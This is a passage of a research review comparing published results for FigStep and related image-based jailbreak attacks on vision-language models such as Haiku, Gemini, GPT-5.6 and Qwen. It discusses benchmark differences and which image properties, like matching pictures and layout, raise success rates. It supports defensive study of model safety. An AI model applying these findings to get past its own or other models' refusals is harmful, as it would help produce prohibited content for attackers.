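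FigStep succeeded on 33.2% of requests against Llama 4 Maverick, so their setup didn't make the attack weak in general. That rate is reasonably close to the 43.3% that Zhang, Yang and colleagues found for a Llama 4 model on HADES with up to five attempts.

Differences in the requests may explain part of the gap, since HADES has no categories for cybercrime, misinformation or chemical and biological weapons. The teams may also have rewritten the requests as list titles in different ways, or reached Haiku through services with different filters. Until someone runs both sets of requests the same way, the 33% is best treated as one team's result, not Haiku's usual failure rate.

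The gap is reversed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. FigStep succeeded on about half of the HADES requests but only 5% of Zhu and colleagues' HarmBench requests, or 8% counting partial successes. HADES therefore isn't simply easier for models to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the reversal for Qwen3-VL-32B. They didn't test MM-SafetyBench's text-only images, but the version that adds a picture of the subject fully succeeded on 3.5% of requests against this model, compared with 45.3% in Azulay and colleagues' single-attempt test. FigStep did better than those images on all five models Zhu and colleagues tested. The large reversals for Haiku and Qwen3-VL-32B thus depend on one study, and other teams' results for each model cast doubt on half of the comparison.

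GPT-5.6 had a FigStep rate of 17.3% in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' test, compared with 3.0% for GPT-5.2 in the earlier study. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's newer model was less safe, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies, also had a rate about five times as high in the later one. The GPT model did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in each study, as one would expect if the difference came from the method.

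Leaving out MM-SafetyBench's five milder topics on politics, government and advice barely changes the average rates, which become 17.7% for GPT-5.6 and 16.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those topics therefore don't explain the higher rates this time. GPT-5.6 gave a prohibited answer to only 3.5% of the political lobbying questions, whereas Ying and colleagues found rates above 90% across the same five topics for GPT-4V and GPT-4o. GPT-6 seems to have been much stricter about what counts as harm. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran typed baselines on three open-weight models but not on GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

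### Closed models and larger models weren't always safer

Reza and colleagues found clear exceptions to the earlier pattern, in which closed models resisted FigStep better than open-weight ones. FigStep succeeded on 88% to 89% of requests against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only 1.6% against Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

The Gemini result is surprising because Jia and colleagues had reported 15.8% for the same model. The main reason for the difference is more likely to be different questions or filter settings than Jia and colleagues' strict definition of success. Reza and colleagues' judge gave the model's answers an average of 7.7 out of 10 for detail and 4.5 out of 5 for toxicity, so many of them would probably have passed a strict test too.

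Size had no consistent effect either. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, FigStep succeeded on 80.1% of requests against the 2-billion-parameter model but on only 1.5% to 3.2% against the three larger ones. The smallest InternVL3.5 model was also the most vulnerable in its family, at 62.3%, but the 38-billion-parameter version (10.7%) was slightly more vulnerable than the 8-billion one (5.9%). In Azulay and colleagues' test, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was over three times as vulnerable as the 32-billion one. Haiku's small size is therefore a reason not to generalize from its result, but it doesn't by itself explain the high rate.

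The new attacks had an advantage in some of these comparisons. Reza and colleagues gave their own attack five attempts per request and FigStep only one, which makes FigStep look weaker but doesn't affect its single-attempt rate. Azulay and colleagues' results are less suspect here. With five attempts, FigStep beat all of their own attacks against Haiku.

### Which property of the image matters

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues published the most carefully controlled study of jailbreak images in October 2026. Published attacks differ in many ways, so readers can't tell from their success rates which feature of an image makes a model comply. The team changed only the image and kept the harmful instruction the same. Before testing the models, they measured each image's visual complexity, compressed file size, number of separate pictures and similarity to the request, and recorded whether the pictures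 were photographs or AI-generated. They attributed a change in success to one property only if the other measured properties stayed the same.

They first ran several published attacks, including FigStep, on 313 requests from StrongREJECT. Each model gave one answer per request, and GPT-4o mini scored it.

| Model | FigStep success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% |
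| Gemma 3, 4B | 29% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 9B | 73% |

GPT-4o's result of zero successes doesn't depend on where the team set the threshold. An answer had to score at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 to count as a success, and the highest of the 312 scores was 0.011. OpenAI's moderation system rejected the one remaining request before the model could answer.

FigStep never succeeded against GPT-4o, but another published attack, which combines several pictures, succeeded 28.4% of the time. GPT-4o gave prohibited answers to 1.3% of the typed requests and to none when the team attached an unrelated harmless picture. FigStep therefore gave an attacker no advantage over simply typing the request.

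The FigStep rates also depended on how the image was composed. When the team changed what surrounded the text but kept the request the same, the rate rose by as much as 34 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 16 for GLM-4.1V-Thinking. It rose by four points or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, and GPT-4o still refused everything. The FigStep rate for some open-weight models therefore partly depends on the layout, while the rates for the two closed models stayed low in all versions tested.

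Several image properties changed together in those tests, so the team couldn't tell which one was responsible. Only one comparison in the study met their standard for identifying a single cause. It used the attack that combines several pictures, with AI-generated scenes related to each request. When the team gave each request a scene made for a different one, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 11.9 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16 points). Pictures that matched the request apparently made the model more likely to answer.

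To check whether the swapped scenes had made the model more cautious by showing a second kind of harm, the team swapped scenes only between requests in the same category. The rate still fell, from 23.2% to 14.3%, so a mismatch between categories can't explain most of the effect.

The finding may not apply to other models. The team found no clear effect in the other four, though the test could have missed changes smaller than about six to ten points. The team drew no conclusion from Claude's results because Anthropic's systems intercepted some versions of the images more often than others.

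Azulay and colleagues' results fit the idea that a relevant picture helps an attacker. Adding a picture of the subject to MM-SafetyBench's text raised the single-attempt success rate for five of the six models, including from 32.7% to 45.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 5.0% to 11.5% for Haiku. But ordinary FigStep images contain only text, so a relevant picture can't explain why FigStep's success rate ranged from 0% to 73% across the five models in the October study. The judge's scoring can't explain a range that wide either, because its scores differed from a second AI judge's by at most 18 points.
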